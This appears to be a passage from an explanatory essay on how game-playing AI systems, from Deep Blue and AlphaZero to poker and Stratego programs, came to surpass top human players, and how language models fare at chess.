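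Deep Blue had more than twice as many chips in 1997 as in 1996, but the team thought the earlier search was good enough and spent most of the time between the matches improving how the machine evaluated positions. The new chips recognised over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400. The team added some of these features after test games against Joel Benjamin, who had beaten a smaller version of the machine 2–0. Deep Blue therefore combined great speed with a lot of human chess knowledge.

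Deep Blue beat Kasparov by one point over six games, which doesn't show that it was the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) says engines overtook the best human players in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, above Kasparov's 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 2005, when Shredder 9 passed human level on an ordinary PC. Both compare engine and human ratings from separate pools of players, so the true date could be a few years earlier or later.

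The date when machines passed the best players also depends on how long players have to think. In 1988 Deep Thought, an earlier machine by some of the people who built Deep Blue, became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. But it lost a correspondence match, in which players can take days over a move, to Mike Valvo. Campbell and colleagues concluded that Valvo had searched significantly deeper than their machine.

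### AlphaZero's training

Deep Blue's method did not work for Go. *Learning to Play* explains that nobody could write successful rules for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn the game. The first AlphaGo began by learning from human games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started from random play and used the same algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle:

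1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game.
2. A search uses these numbers to decide which lines to explore. The program then plays a move, favouring those the search visited most.
3. When the game ends, training adjusts the network so that its predictions move closer to the actual result and its move probabilities move closer to the search's.

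In symbols, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction. For each move, π is the probability the search gave it, p is the probability the network gave it, and Σ adds up the terms for all moves. If the network predicted 0.6 and then lost, the first term is 1.6², or 2.56, and training changes the weights to reduce it. Search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network has a slightly stronger player to learn from at every stage.

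AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight. But it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games, so the four hours of chess training took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, which puts it 100 rating points ahead. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute per move, so it couldn't save time for difficult positions. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, according to Scientific American. That result puts it about 52 rating points ahead.

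AlphaZero did this while searching 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network was not trained on Go.

### Poker and the right amount of bluffing

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and a move's value depends only on the position and what follows. In poker, a bet's value also depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with other cards.

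Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. The opponent must pay $100 to see the cards and wins $200 if the bet was a bluff. If q is the share of bets that are bluffs, calling breaks even when 200q = 100(1 − q), which gives q = 1/3. A player who bluffs more often than that loses money to an opponent who always calls, and one who bluffs less often earns too little from good hands because the opponent can safely fold.

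A poker program has to find the right mixture of actions for all the hands it might hold. In Texas hold'em each player has two hidden cards, which gives 52 × 51 / 2, or 1,326, possible hands, few enough for a program to consider them all.

By 2015, researchers had a winning strategy for one form of poker, according to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022). In 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have. Their program Pluribus did the same in the six-player game in 2019.

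The step to six players matters in theory. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With three or more players there is no such guarantee, since two players can hurt a third even without meaning to. Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game without that guarantee.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ ways to arrange one side's pieces, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in hold'em. (Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* gives 10⁶⁶ arrangements, which matches the number for both sides together.) The leading poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows,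 so they were useless for Stratego.

DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games of Stratego against people in 2022 and reached the top three on the Gravon website, The Decoder reports. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer says he would expect it to do very well at the World Championship. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues say in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that it did not reach the level of the top players.

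The evidence is much stronger for their own program, Ataraxos, which played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games only about one time in 4,000.

Ataraxos also learned by playing against itself, but hidden information makes this less stable than in chess. A learner that always shifts towards whatever beats its current play can go round in circles, such as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Sokota and colleagues prevented this by penalising the program for moving too far from random play or changing too much at once. Early in training, they allowed large changes and applied a strong penalty, then gradually reduced both.

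During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos draws many plausible arrangements from these predictions, plays out each candidate move for up to 40 plies, and averages the predicted results. It then raises the probability of the moves that did well and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so that its play stays unpredictable. This took about 1.26 seconds per move, less than Niemeijer needed.

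Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. De Boer considered this a large handicap for the machine. These conditions make for a better test than a short match, though 20 games is far fewer than the million or so that the KataGo attacker needed.

Training took a week on 16 data-centre graphics processors and cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the computing cost was roughly one five-hundredth of DeepNash's.

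### Decades to cross, hours to train

AI Impacts (2020), a project that studies the pace of AI progress, estimated how long machines took to cross the range of human skill at several tasks.

| Task | Range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
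| Classifying images | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

The starting dates are the least reliable part of these figures. The chess figure relies on an unsourced rating of about 800 for a 1957 program, taken from a 1999 chart. The Go figure has no firm starting date, only evidence that programs had passed beginners by 1987.

The end dates also involve some guesswork. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that AlphaGo's three wins over Ke Jie in May 2017 don't prove that it was the better player. But a version from October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win at least 11 per cent of its games against Ke, the October version should have been at least his equal. This assumes that results against one opponent predict results against another. The attacks on KataGo show that this isn't always true, but the conclusion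 is hardly in doubt here.

The figures in the table measure how long researchers took to find good methods and get enough computing power. Once they had both, AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in a few hours. The table doesn't establish a trend towards faster crossings, because the ranges differ and people began writing StarCraft programs when computers were already fast.

### What the games share

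All five games have exact rules that a computer can apply, and each ends with a clear result, so a program can practise without a human opponent or judge. Ataraxos finished 163 million practice games, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

Hidden information and extra players make games harder to learn, but they have not stopped machines from passing the best players. Practice is less reliable for physical games, because a simulated ball or drone never behaves exactly like a real one. Sony's table tennis robot still had a mixed record against male professionals in 2026.

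In the online war game Generals.io, two players move armies across a grid, see only the squares near their own, and have half a second per turn. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a week on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores put it about 180 and 100 rating points ahead of them, far less than Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. Some of the program's lead may come from quick reactions.

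### The argument that machines can pass the best people

These cases support an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The best people are far from the ceiling of these games.
2. Where a machine can generate practice and score the results, it can improve without human examples.
3. So passing the best person is mainly a matter of method and computing.

How far the best people fall short of perfect play depends on the game. There is good evidence of a large gap in chess and Go, where engines play far better than any person, and reasonably good evidence in Stratego. The gap is less clear in draughts, where Tinsley drew all six of his games with Chinook in 1994. Even a perfect program could not have forced a win against him if he made no serious mistakes. In noughts and crosses, any careful adult plays perfectly, so no machine can do better.

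It is also hard to know in advance how close people are to the limit of a skill. Go professionals could only guess until a stronger player existed. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, considers whether people might be close to the limit in work like scientific research, where even a far cleverer mind would have to wait for experiments. He sees no evidence that they are, and argues that evolution did not shape our brains for such work.

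AlphaZero, Ataraxos and the Generals.io program all show that machines can improve without human examples, but someone still has to arrange practice that a beginner can learn from. In full-size Generals.io, a program that moves at random almost never captures the enemy base, so it gets no useful feedback. Straka and colleagues had to start with the bases two to six squares apart and move them further apart as the program improved. Playing against itself can also leave a program with weaknesses, as KataGo's trouble with rings showed.

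The conclusion also depends on improvement not stalling below the level of the best people. DeepNash had far more computing power than Ataraxos but, according to Sokota and colleagues, it did stall. AlphaStar also fell short of the top players under its tighter limits. Judging by the history of the other games, someone will probably find a better method, but the two premises don't guarantee it.

Better methods seem to matter at least as much as more computing. Based on a test with versions of Stockfish, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 per cent of chess engines' progress to faster hardware and the rest to better software. In Stratego, the better method won with a tiny fraction of the computing.

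This makes the conclusion less informative than it sounds. If a machine fails, we can always say that nobody has found the right method yet, so no failure could refute the claim. I think the argument gives good reason to expect that machines can pass people at a well-defined game with room for improvement, but very little indication of when. Twenty years passed between Deep Blue's win and AlphaGo's over Ke Jie, and researchers could not have avoided most of that wait by spending more money in 1997.

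### Did researchers choose games that suit machines?

One objection is that these games are a biased sample, because they have exact rules and reward fast calculation, which suits computers. Newman partly agrees. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, because brains are terrible at arithmetic. Chess suits people better, and computers took much longer to surpass them at it, which fits the view that machines first overtake people at whatever people do badly.

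Researchers took up Go and Stratego partly because existing programs played them so badly, which makes the sample less biased than it looks. But it includes only games, and stronger evidence comes from other tasks with answers that someone can check.

The results Newman cited have changed a great deal since he wrote. In February 2025 he reported that the best models solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. The hardest part, Tier 4, came out that July, when the best model scored about 5 per cent on it. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of 43 problems in September 2026.

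He also named ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, as a rare test on which people could still clearly beat machines. OpenAI's o3 had cost about $2,900 per puzzle to run on problems that Newman could usually work out in five or ten seconds. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

These results count against the idea that machines do well only at board games. They don't support the claim about learning without human examples, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Answers outside games are also harder to check than a checkmate, which the rules define. Epoch AI (2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

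The objection still applies to tasks without an agreed score. Newman mentions raising a child and running a company. A machine can't practice either one millions of times, and people would disagree about whether it had succeeded.

### Language models at the chessboard

A general-purpose language model can discuss chess strategy at length but plays far worse than a chess engine. *ChessArena*, a 2026 paper by Liu, He and colleagues, tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose moves at random.

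The best models of 2025 did rather better in another test. Google's Game Arena gave them the game as text and didn't let them use outside tools, including chess engines. Chessdom gives the winner, o3, an estimated human rating of 1686 and the runner-up, Grok 4, 1395. On that estimate, o3 was about as strong as the weakest group in Gobet's Swiss experiment.

There is little evidence on newer models. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post from July 2026, reports that language models barely reach novice level on a test called ChessBench. It says they lose track of the pieces and sometimes make illegal moves. A chatbot wrote the post's summary, so I would not rely on its explanation. Liu and colleagues first released their work in September 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may play much better.

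The transformer design is probably not what holds language models back at chess. DeepMind's chess network is also a transformer, and it plays well without search despite being much smaller than the leading language models, though it can't do anything except play chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that specialised engines such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt".
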